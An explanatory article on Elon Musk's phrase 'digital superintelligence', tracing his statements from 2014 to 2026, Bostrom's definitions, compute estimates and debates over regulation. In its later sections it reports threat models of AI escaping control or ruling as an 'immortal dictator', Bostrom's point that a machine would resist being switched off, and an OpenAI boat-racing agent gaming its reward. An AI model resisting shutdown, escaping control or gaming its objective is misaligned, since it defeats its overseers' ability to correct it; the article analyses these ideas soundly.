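# "Digital superintelligence": Elon Musk's phrase for AI beyond humans

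## Where the phrase comes from and when Musk has used it

"Digital superintelligence" is a phrase that the businessman Elon Musk has used since 2014 for artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on computers and surpasses human intelligence. Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit AI laboratory, and he later sued it for abandoning that structure. He also founded Neuralink, which develops implants that link the brain to a computer, and the AI company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and has been called SpaceXAI since 2026. Musk first posted the phrase to express a fear, but by 2025 he expected digital superintelligence to arrive, and his own company was trying to build it.

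The phrase builds on three older terms. Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as playing Go or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Musk does not always keep to these distinctions. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports that in Dubai in February 2017, Musk distinguished the AI in self-driving cars from "deep AI", which he equated with AGI and described as smarter than the smartest humans on earth. By the definitions above, such a machine would be beyond AGI. So when Musk talks of AGI, or simply of AI, he may mean what he elsewhere calls digital superintelligence or something much weaker, and often the only way to tell is from his exact words and when he said them.

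### The posts of 3 August 2014

Bostrom, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014. Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August, a month before the American edition came out. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both posts Musk wrote about it that day. "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom," Musk wrote. "We need to be super careful with AI." He added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes."

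Musk used the phrase in the other post, where he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable."

A bootloader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, is a small program that runs when a computer starts up. It prepares the machine and loads the operating system. After that it may well stay on the disk, but it does nothing more. Musk compares humanity to the bootloader and digital superintelligence to the larger program it loads.

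The two posts express different worries, although press reports usually print them side by side. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about AI killing people. In the second post, Musk feared that humans would turn out to be only a preliminary, and the word "just" conveys most of that fear. An operating system does not have to erase the bootloader to run without it. Arena Magazine takes the image further and concludes that, if Musk is right, humans exist to bring such an intelligence into being. Musk did not go that far in 2014. He wrote that humans would probably serve as the bootloader, but not what would happen to them afterward.

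Musk was already worried about AI before Bostrom's book gave him a vocabulary for it. Arena Magazine traces his concern to a conversation in 2012 with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth, and Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligent AI could follow the colonists there. Musk invested in DeepMind, which Google bought early in 2014, and in another AI company, Vicarious. In remarks quoted in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk*, he said he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" rather than earn a return, because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there".

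### Uses before Musk

The worry goes back to the nineteenth century. A short Gigaom broadcast opens with Musk's post and compares it with "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that they would become conscious and replace us. Gigaom says he seemed "positively ecstatic" at the prospect.

"Superintelligence" began as a religious word. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the earliest use in the Oxford English Dictionary, which refers to "the Divine Superintelligence". A University of Nottingham blog post traces the word's meaning from the divine to the spiritual and then to computers. Its author searched a newspaper database and found the first use in English-language news in 1977, in connection with *Michaelmas*, a science fiction novel by Algis Budrys.

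The adjective "digital" was also already used in this field. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote about "the invention of digital intelligence" in January 2011. Salamon (2011) cited past speed-ups in economic growth to argue that innovation might not stay as slow as it is now once such machines exist. The next section is headed "Digital intelligence may improve rapidly, once it gets started". Both halves of Musk's phrase were therefore in use more than three years before he posted it.

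It is harder to establish whether anyone had combined "digital" and "superintelligence" before Musk. His post is the earliest dated example of the full phrase found so far, but that is weak evidence that he coined it, since "digital" is an obvious word to add for anyone who wants to exclude enhanced human brains. Neither Pasick nor Arena Magazine credits him with coining it.

### The wording from 2014 to 2025

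Musk returned to the subject many times after August 2014, usually in different words. His main statements up to mid-2025 follow.

- October 2014, Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," Musk told students, in the account that the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* gives. His term throughout was "artificial intelligence".
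- 2016, on stage with the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg of the technology site Recode. Here he used the exact phrase. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, has him warning that "not all AI futures are benign" and beginning a sentence with "If we recreate some digital superintelligence".
- February 2017, World Government Summit, Dubai. Musk predicted "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence", as Fortune (2017) reported. This was his proposal for symbiosis, in which people join with AI through a fast link between brain and computer.
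- 7 September 2018, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a long-form interview podcast. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Musk recalls a comment he made "some years ago" and says "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI".
- November 2018, the television programme *Axios on HBO*. AI is "just digital intelligence", he said in the interview that Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises, and it would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin".
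- October 2024, Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh. Speaking of AI, he called it "most likely going to be great" and put the chance "that it goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024).
- 28 February 2025, Rogan again. The passage on machines overtaking people, which Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* extracts from a transcript, opens "in terms of silicon consciousness".
- 2 April 2025, X, the former Twitter. Musk used the exact phrase: "As I mentioned several years ago," he wrote, "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." Arena Magazine prints the post in full.
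- July 2025, while presenting plans to put xAI's chatbot Grok into Tesla's robots. He called the speed of AI's progress "in some ways a little terrifying", in the words that Fortune (2025) reported.

Writers often misquote the bootloader line. They sometimes attribute "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" to Musk's 2018 interview with Joe Rogan, but in that episode's discussion of AI the sentence ends in "AI". A second transcription, in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, places "effectively" differently but also ends the sentence in "AI". Telecom Live's *Elon Musk warns again* gets the date wrong, describing a later post as repeating something that Musk "originally made in 2019". He may have repeated it that year, but the original dates from 2014.

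### From warning to expectation

The 2014 and 2025 posts are the best ones to compare because Musk wrote both himself and meant the second as a sequel to the first. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the bootloader and thought it unfortunate that it probably was. The 2025 post drops "hope", "unfortunately" and "just", leaving a flat observation that doesn't show whether he minds. Arena Magazine reads the later post as coming from a man who had given up after a decade of trying, though it also finds some awe in it. The text alone does not strongly support either reading.

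Musk's 2018 conversation with Rogan somewhat supports the first reading. Asked whether AI was still one of his main worries, Musk said yes, but less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He explained that he had spent years urging people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that this had been futile. He said AI was "not necessarily bad", but was certain to be outside human control. He had therefore begun to shift from warning about AI to expecting it well before he owned an AI company, so a wish to sell AI cannot be the whole explanation. By October 2024, when Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the Riyadh remarks, Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI and mentioning the good outcome first.

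Musk continued to warn of the danger. On Rogan's show in February 2025, he called "awesome" the most likely result but also mentioned a 20 percent chance of annihilation, and his "terrifying" remark came five months later. His suggestion that people might still prevent digital superintelligence from arriving faded, however. In 2014 he told people to be "super careful", but by April 2025 he was saying that humanity appeared to be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence.

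### October 2026

At the end of September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk took up the new name early on 4 October, posting "No more AI / SI / It's better" on X, as Pearl reported the same day. He then replied to his own post with "It always was" and a picture of the cover of Bostrom's book. When a user asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, he answered, "Yes, we will make that change."

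Trump's term and Bostrom's differ, although the book cover suggests they are the same. Bostrom's word marks a threshold that a machine has to cross, while Trump's covers everything that people now call AI, a label that Pearl points out one manufacturer uses for a rice cooker. In a second article, *Elon Musk Is a Trillionaire Again*, Pearl (2026) asked what "superintelligence" can mean once "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, and suspected that Musk simply wanted to please a president who controls federal contracts. That may be so, but Musk had by then been using Bostrom's word for twelve years, so his liking for it needs no political explanation. His willingness to apply it to every chatbot is harder to explain by his long use of the word.

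During the same days, Musk returned to the bootloader comparison, this time approvingly, and said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), published on 5 October, described this as a recasting of his old warning and added that he was still raising concerns about AI safety. The article uses "machine intelligence" in its headline and "digital superintelligence" in the line below, both without quotation marks, so it is not evidence that Musk repeated the full phrase.

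Musk's view has still changed a great deal. In an earlier post, which Gizmodo quotes, he predicted that an AI built to think in the long term "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". In that post, the AI helps humans travel to the stars. In his October 2026 wording, the superintelligence itself makes the journey, and humanity succeeds by having launched it. He had come to see the outcome he called unfortunate in 2014 as one way for things to go well, though his new wording does not settle whether any people go along.

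Two weeks later he sounded less sure. In a post of 19 October he predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would leave many people "one-shotted", gaming slang for being defeated by a single blow, and wrote, "I might be one of them." EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) noted that he had not defined the slang or explicitly identified the intelligences as AI. Because he had adopted "SI" as his name for all AI within the previous month, he could have meant the chatbots already in use just as easily as machines beyond any human.

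## What counts as digital superintelligence

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (1998) defined "superintelligence" in the paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, sixteen years before Musk recommended his book. He meant an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and he named social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

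The 2014 book replaces the list of fields with "virtually all domains" and the best human brains with humans in general. The standard did not fall, because Bostrom goes on to explain that he has the best current human minds in view. He also divides superintelligence into three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a human mind running on a computer at ten thousand times its normal speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
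- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. It does best on problems that its members can split into parts and work on separately.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom thought that any one of these could eventually build the other two.

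### What the word "digital" leaves out

The book describes five paths to superintelligence, and the word "digital" in Musk's phrase rules out some of them. He seems to use it as the opposite of "biological". In his June 2025 talk at AI Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he described intelligence as either digital or biological, according to a Chinese-language transcript.

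Two of the paths are plainly digital. One is AI as people usually understand it, a program that engineers write or train. The other is whole brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. They would need to copy the brain's parts and connections accurately enough, but would not need to understand how it thinks.

"Digital" also clearly excludes biological enhancement, such as selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations. A brain-computer interface produces a hybrid of tissue and machine. The last path is to improve the networks and organisations through which people think together. "Digital" excludes these as long as their members are people, but would include an organisation made up entirely of AI programs.

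Bostrom expected biology to produce weak forms of superintelligence at most, and he gave several reasons why digital minds could go further. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, but can travel between processors at up to the speed of light. Computers can also be as big as a warehouse, while the skull limits the size of the brain.

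Clock speed exaggerates the machine's lead, since a brain has around a hundred billion neurons working at once. The software advantages are harder to discount. The owner of a digital mind can copy it exactly, about as quickly as a file, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Engineers can edit the mind, test the change and undo it. Copies can also exchange memories directly and share a goal, so they avoid some of the conflicts of interest that slow human organisations.

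### Musk's definition, clause by clause

In the same 2025 talk, Musk defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". This resembles Bostrom's definition but differs on how far the machine must surpass humans, which humans it must surpass, and in which domains.

Musk doesn't specify how far AI must surpass humans. A machine slightly better than the best human at each task would meet his definition, but not Bostrom's, which requires a large lead.

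Musk's definition is stricter than Bostrom's about domains. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, and he considers only cognitive performance. Under Musk's "anything", a machine would not qualify if even one person still did better at a single task. He was speaking on stage and probably did not mean it so literally. But if he meant "most things", he has not said how many, so it is difficult to tell when a machine has crossed the threshold.

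The comparison with "any human" is also more demanding than it looks, because the machine has to beat the mathematician at mathematics and the diplomat at diplomacy, although no human could do both. Musk used a weaker wording in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). That wording leaves out "at anything", so a machine could meet it by being more capable overall than each person, even if it lost to some specialists in their own subjects.

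Both wordings describe a single-human threshold, the point at which AI is smarter than any one person. Musk also talks of an all-humans threshold, at which AI exceeds the intelligence of all people combined, and he expects it some years later. The two thresholds can be far apart, because a machine better than any one chemist still could not do as much in a day as all the world's chemists combined.

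Once a developer has one machine at the single-human threshold, it can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow, so much of the remaining distance to the threshold of all humans combined is a matter of hardware. More hardware would not close the whole gap, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A million copies would lack the variety of a million people, who can notice one another's errors.

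### Five hard cases

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. It meets neither definition, however large its lead in these games, because it can do nothing else. In his book, Bostrom says the same of a chess program.

An emulated brain is digital, but an emulation of an ordinary person at ordinary speed is no smarter than that person. At ten thousand times the speed, it becomes what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Whether it meets Musk's definition depends on whether thinking faster counts as being smarter. Given ten thousand years to think, an average person might solve most problems that a great mathematician solves in one year, or might never have the necessary idea. Transhumanists in the 1990s already distinguished weak superintelligence, which is only faster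 than a human mind, from strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively smarter (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*).

A person with a brain implant is a more awkward case for Musk, since this is the symbiosis he proposes. Bostrom's *FAQ* allows a superintelligence to run on "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry". He later came to doubt that interfaces would lead to superintelligence, but his definition would still count one that did. Musk's phrase does not clearly cover such a person, whose mind is only partly digital. Someone with an implant is also still a human, so under Musk's definition each improvement in implants would, oddly, raise the level a machine has to reach to be "smarter than any human".

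In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual can, but he wrote that such groups are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

An online reading group on Bostrom's book later discussed whether organisations are really so slow. Its *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. A guard may respond as quickly as someone protecting their own gum, because the company had planned for theft months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and hired the guard. This answers part of Bostrom's objection, but a company is still slow to deal with problems nobody there foresaw. By the 2014 definition, an organisation could become a collective superintelligence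 if its members worked together far better than those of any organisation do now, but it would not be a digital one while people did the thinking.

The leading AI models of late 2026 are the hardest to classify. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Very few mathematicians ever prove anything as important. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of responding that it did not know.

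A careful person recognises the limits of their knowledge better than the model does, so the model does not meet the standard of being smarter than any human at anything. Bostrom's definition tolerates a few weak domains, but this weakness would count against the model in many fields at once, because doctors, lawyers and engineers all depend on recognising those limits.

A high general score also does not show that a model meets either definition, because both depend on how it does across the whole range of subjects, including its worst ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best. The index combines many tests into one number, and a model can raise that number without improving in its worst subject.

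### All humans combined, in operations per second

Musk has tied the all-humans threshold to total computing power, so one can at least try to calculate whether AI has reached it by comparing the operations per second of all AI chips with those of all human brains.

Estimates of one brain's computing power vary widely. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied about a hundred billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina, whose work computers could already imitate.

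In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared several such methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He gave a chance of under 10% that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Multiplying his central figure of 10¹⁵ by 8.2 billion people gives 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations a second for humanity.

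The research group Epoch AI converts every type of AI chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The group's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The world's AI chips could therefore perform about 4 × 10²² operations a second.

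By this count humanity was ahead by a factor of about 200, and all the AI chips in the world matched the brains of some 40 million people, about the population of Canada. The lead is shrinking. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total grows at the same pace, the date on which it overtakes humanity depends on the estimate for one brain:

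| Operations per second for one brain | All 8.2 billion people | Humanity's lead in March 2026 | AI chips catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 8.2 × 10²² | 2 times | around January 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's estimate) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 20 times | mid-2029 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 200 times | end of 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 times | end of 2036 |

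A ten-thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten years, because the growth is exponential. But the growth may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026.

How long the gap takes to close also depends on how chips are measured. H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the amount of work the world's chips could do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At Li's faster rate, a 200-fold gap would close in about three and a half years, in the autumn of 2029,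 instead of nearly six.

The world's chips also don't form one intellect. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 million brains by the central estimate.

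More fundamentally, operations per second measure how much computing a machine does, not how intelligent it is. A single H100 performs about twice as many as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If that were enough, the first H100 would have crossed the single-human threshold. But Carlsmith says his figure is enough only with the right software, which may be very hard to create, and with enough memory to keep the processors busy. Total computing power is therefore a poor test of whether AI has passed all humans combined. It is more useful for estimating how many copies of a human-level program the world could run, once one exists.

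### Two other meanings in current use

In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used "superintelligence" for an AI that would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals. He wants to give it to everyone, and he contrasted his aim with that of companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

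"Personal" thus refers to who controls the AI. Zuckerberg set no level of ability it must reach, so an assistant could fit his description and still be worse than people at many things. If he meant one human-level mind for every person alive, all running at once, they would need the same 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations a second, about 200 times the computing power the world had in March 2026.

The US government's "Super Intelligence" is broader still. Trump's order changed the name of AI but not its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*. A definition that Congress passed in 2020, which many federal rules rely on, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so it includes spam filters. An agency can therefore report that it has bought "Super Intelligence" without claiming that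 the product is smarter than any person. The official term differs from "superintelligence" only in writing, by its capitals and the space in the middle.

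## Why Musk calls it more dangerous than nuclear weapons

### The argument at South by Southwest

Musk made his best-known case for regulating AI on 11 March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, Texas. Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, put the audience's questions to him, including one about why AI experts did not share his fears. Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018) gives most of his answer but omits his remarks on narrow AI, which Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, quotes. The argument has four steps:

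1. Narrow AI will cost jobs and produce "better weaponry", but it is not a "species-level risk". Digital superintelligence is.
2. AI is improving exponentially, and the experts underestimate it. Musk's evidence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and its successors.
3. Nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, and AI is more dangerous than warheads.
4. A public body should therefore gain "insight" into what AI developers are doing, and then oversight, to confirm that they are working safely.

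"Mark my words," Musk said in 2018, "AI is far more dangerous than nukes." In 2014 he had written "potentially more dangerous". The missing "potentially" matters. Musk had set narrow AI aside, so "AI" here has to mean digital superintelligence, which did not exist in 2018 and could only be potentially dangerous. Quoted on its own, as in Syrmopoulos's headline, the sentence sounds like a claim about the AI that people already had.

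### What AlphaGo showed

Musk said that AlphaGo went from losing to reasonably good players to beating everyone in "maybe six to nine months", but it took longer. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

Musk was right that DeepMind's Go machine surprised the experts. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that even top researchers had expected AI to need another decade to master Go. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed its machine, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, said such a machine was unlikely to exist. Musk argued that experts define themselves by their intelligence and dislike the idea of a smarter machine. That is a guess about their motives, and they could have had those motives and still been right.

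A run of victories also doesn't show that progress is exponential. In the same talk, Musk applied his reasoning to self-driving cars and wrongly predicted that by the end of 2019 they would handle "essentially all modes of driving" far more safely than people. A Go program can play millions of games against itself under fixed rules and always learns who won, but a car can't practice that way on real roads.

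The evidence for general ability was weaker still. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat AlphaGo 100 games to none. Musk credited this win to the later AlphaZero, which he said could play basically any game once it had the rules. DeepMind had shown that AlphaZero could play three games, all two-player board games with no hidden information, and had trained a separate copy for each.

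Metz reported that many researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI nevertheless believed this kind of self-learning offered a path to superintelligence. They were partly right, because developers of the general-purpose models of the 2020s did use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo, but only after training the models on enormous amounts of human writing. The progress in Go was therefore a good reason in 2018 to distrust experts' timetables, but not to think that general AI was close.

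### What "more dangerous" could mean

Musk did not explain whether an AI catastrophe would be more likely or worse than a nuclear one, or whether AI is simply harder to control.

Musk's other remarks at SXSW suggest that he thought superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. He expected another world war at some point and feared it would bring a new dark age, but he thought a Mars colony could then help restore civilisation on Earth, so he believed humanity could recover from a nuclear war. A colony would protect people much less from a hostile superintelligence, which, as Hassabis had told him in 2012, could follow them to Mars.

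Musk gave no reason to think an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one. He offered no probability for either, and he said another world war was more likely than not.

The most convincing reason for the comparison is that a superintelligence could be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A warhead does nothing until someone launches it, and inspectors can count warheads. Governments have also reduced the world's nuclear arsenal by 85%, according to *We're told to fear robots*, an essay in Popular Science by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium is to make, and a superintelligence might act without anyone's order. But this argument applies only to a machine that can resist its operators, which no AI could do in 2018.

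Musk's case for an AI regulator does not depend on the nuclear comparison. Governments forbid private firms to own nuclear warheads, rather than inspecting whether firms build them safely. If AI is more dangerous than warheads, a body that gathers information and then supervises companies is a mild response. It is closer to the way governments treat medicines, which have a regulator even though they are far less dangerous than warheads. Musk himself compared the agency he wanted to the US Food and Drug Administration on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019.

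Musk gave a better argument for making the body public in July 2017, when he told US state governors that if a company paused alone, its shareholders would soon ask why it was falling behind. He said regulators had to make "all the teams in the game" pause together (Fortune, 2017).

### Pinker's objection

Two weeks before SXSW, Musk had quarrelled with Pinker over the difference between narrow and general AI. On a podcast, Pinker likened the fear of AI to the fear that the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, would cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He also called Musk hypocritical, saying that if Musk were serious, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars" (quoted in Schilling, 2018, *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*).

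Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that if "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between a car's narrow AI and general AI, humanity was "in deep trouble". *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* (Morris, 2018) reproduces the post, in which Musk wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function".

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a machine with one tries to get the highest score. A car's software has a limited task, but a general system with an open-ended goal might pursue it by any means it could find. This distinction is a fair answer about cars. The million-fold figure is not literal, since nobody had built a general AI whose computing power Musk could measure. OpenAI would have been a better example of hypocrisy for Pinker to choose than Tesla, because Musk had helped to found it and its explicit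 goal, according to Metz, was to create superintelligence with safeguards.

Pinker makes a stronger case in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans want to dominate their rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but an engineer could design a brilliant machine with no such desire.

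Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but he finds this alarming because a very intelligent machine could have a bad goal, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Musk suggested a different answer on *The Joe Rogan Experience* that September. He said the AI taking shape on the internet was largely our "id writ large", because people fill the network with their drives, including hate and fear. He was talking about search engines and social media, but the point applies more directly to language models, which learn from what people write.

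Pinker also finds it absurd that a brilliant AI could cause havoc by misunderstanding an instruction, since working out what people mean is part of intelligence. Metz describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a system to win as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. It won them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. A more intelligent system might have realised that its designers wanted it to race. But Pinker himself distinguishes intelligence from motivation, and by that distinction a system could understand what its designers wanted without being motivated to do it.

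His description of AI programs has not held up well. In 2018 he called each of them an "idiot savant" and knew of no projects to build AGI, although DeepMind and OpenAI were both pursuing it. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. His practical objection has held up better. An AI that designs a faster chip still needs someone to manufacture it, which takes factories, energy and materials from all over the world. This limits how fast an AI could improve its own hardware, but not what it could do with the chips it already has.

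### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was then called Facebook, was more concerned about the harm the warnings might do. He invited Musk to dinner in November 2014, and his researchers tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, as LeCun recalled to Metz. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video from his backyard. He said that panic could delay self-driving cars and medical AI, and that opponents of AI were "arguing against being able to better diagnose people when they're sick", according to LAist.

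Musk answered that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited", which does not address Zuckerberg's point. Musk's distinction at SXSW does address it, because software that reads medical scans is narrow AI, which he wasn't asking anyone to stop building. But earlier in July 2017, in the passage that Fortune quotes, he had asked regulators to make companies "pause" without saying which kind of AI he meant. Zuckerberg's worry about delay was reasonable given that proposal.

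### Who would be in control?

Musk warns about a superintelligence that nobody controls and also about one that its owner controls. He often moves between these two dangers without saying so.

In a November 2018 interview with Axios, Musk compared uncontrolled AI to humans, who pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them. He called this "one possible outcome for us". Humans wanted the land and did not need to hate gorillas to take it, so the analogy shows how indifference could be enough for AI to displace people. But it leaves out a major difference, since people design AI and gorillas did not design humans.

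Musk describes the danger from an AI's owner in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine that opened in April 2018. He says in it that whoever develops "godlike digital super-intelligence" could "take over the world", according to *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018). He also warns of "an immortal dictator", by which he means the AI, since he contrasts it with a human dictator, who eventually dies. *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence* (Holley, 2018) reports this correctly, but Ducharme writes that the dictator is the developer. Within a few sentences, Musk has moved from a company that rules through its AI to an AI that rules by itself.

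The distinction matters because the two dangers call for conflicting remedies. Giving many people access to advanced AI helps if the danger is a powerful owner, but if the danger is a machine that escapes control, every additional developer is another chance for that to happen. Musk told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly. His comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates the problem with this remedy, since nobody proposes to end the nuclear powers' monopoly by giving everyone nuclear weapons.

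Musk told Rogan that the most likely danger on the way to "serious AI" was people using it against one another. He gave Axios the example of cheap drones that use a phone's face-recognition chip to find and kill a particular person, and said they needed no new technology. Such drones use narrow AI, so the harm he considered most likely was different from the one he had called a risk to the species.

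### Seat belts and slow rules

Musk told Rogan in September 2018 that he had become fatalistic, after warning President Barack Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors. In The Singju Post's transcript, he blames how slowly governments make rules. Normally, he said, a new technology hurts or kills people, the public protests, officials investigate, and rules follow years later. He added that the car industry resisted seat belts for more than a decade, even though the figures plainly showed they saved lives.

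"You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous," Musk said of AI. Car makers could add seat belts late because each crash killed only a few people, and others could learn from it. If the first serious accident with a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. The argument is valid for that case, but it assumes that weaker systems will not give useful warning by failing in smaller ways first. The government committee Musk proposed, which would study AI before anyone wrote rules, would be well suited to noticing such failures.

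Musk asked for regulation despite his fatalism. At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, he again raised the risks to civilisation and told senators not to worry about self-driving cars, according to Fortune (2023). In 2026 he proposed a review by rival laboratories.

### The case for merging

If people could neither stop AI nor control it, Musk told Rogan, the best outcome was probably to merge with it. "If you can't beat it, join it." He had already suggested this in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, when someone asked how society could live alongside superintelligence. His argument goes as follows:

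1. People are already cyborgs, because a phone extends their memory and can answer almost any question.
2. The connection is slow, especially from person to machine. People type with two thumbs, which Musk compared to sending information through a "tiny straw".
3. An implant could read signals directly from the brain and turn the straw into a "giant river".
4. AI would then become a third layer of the mind. The limbic system, which Musk treats as the source of primitive drives, is the first, and the cortex, which does the thinking, is the second.
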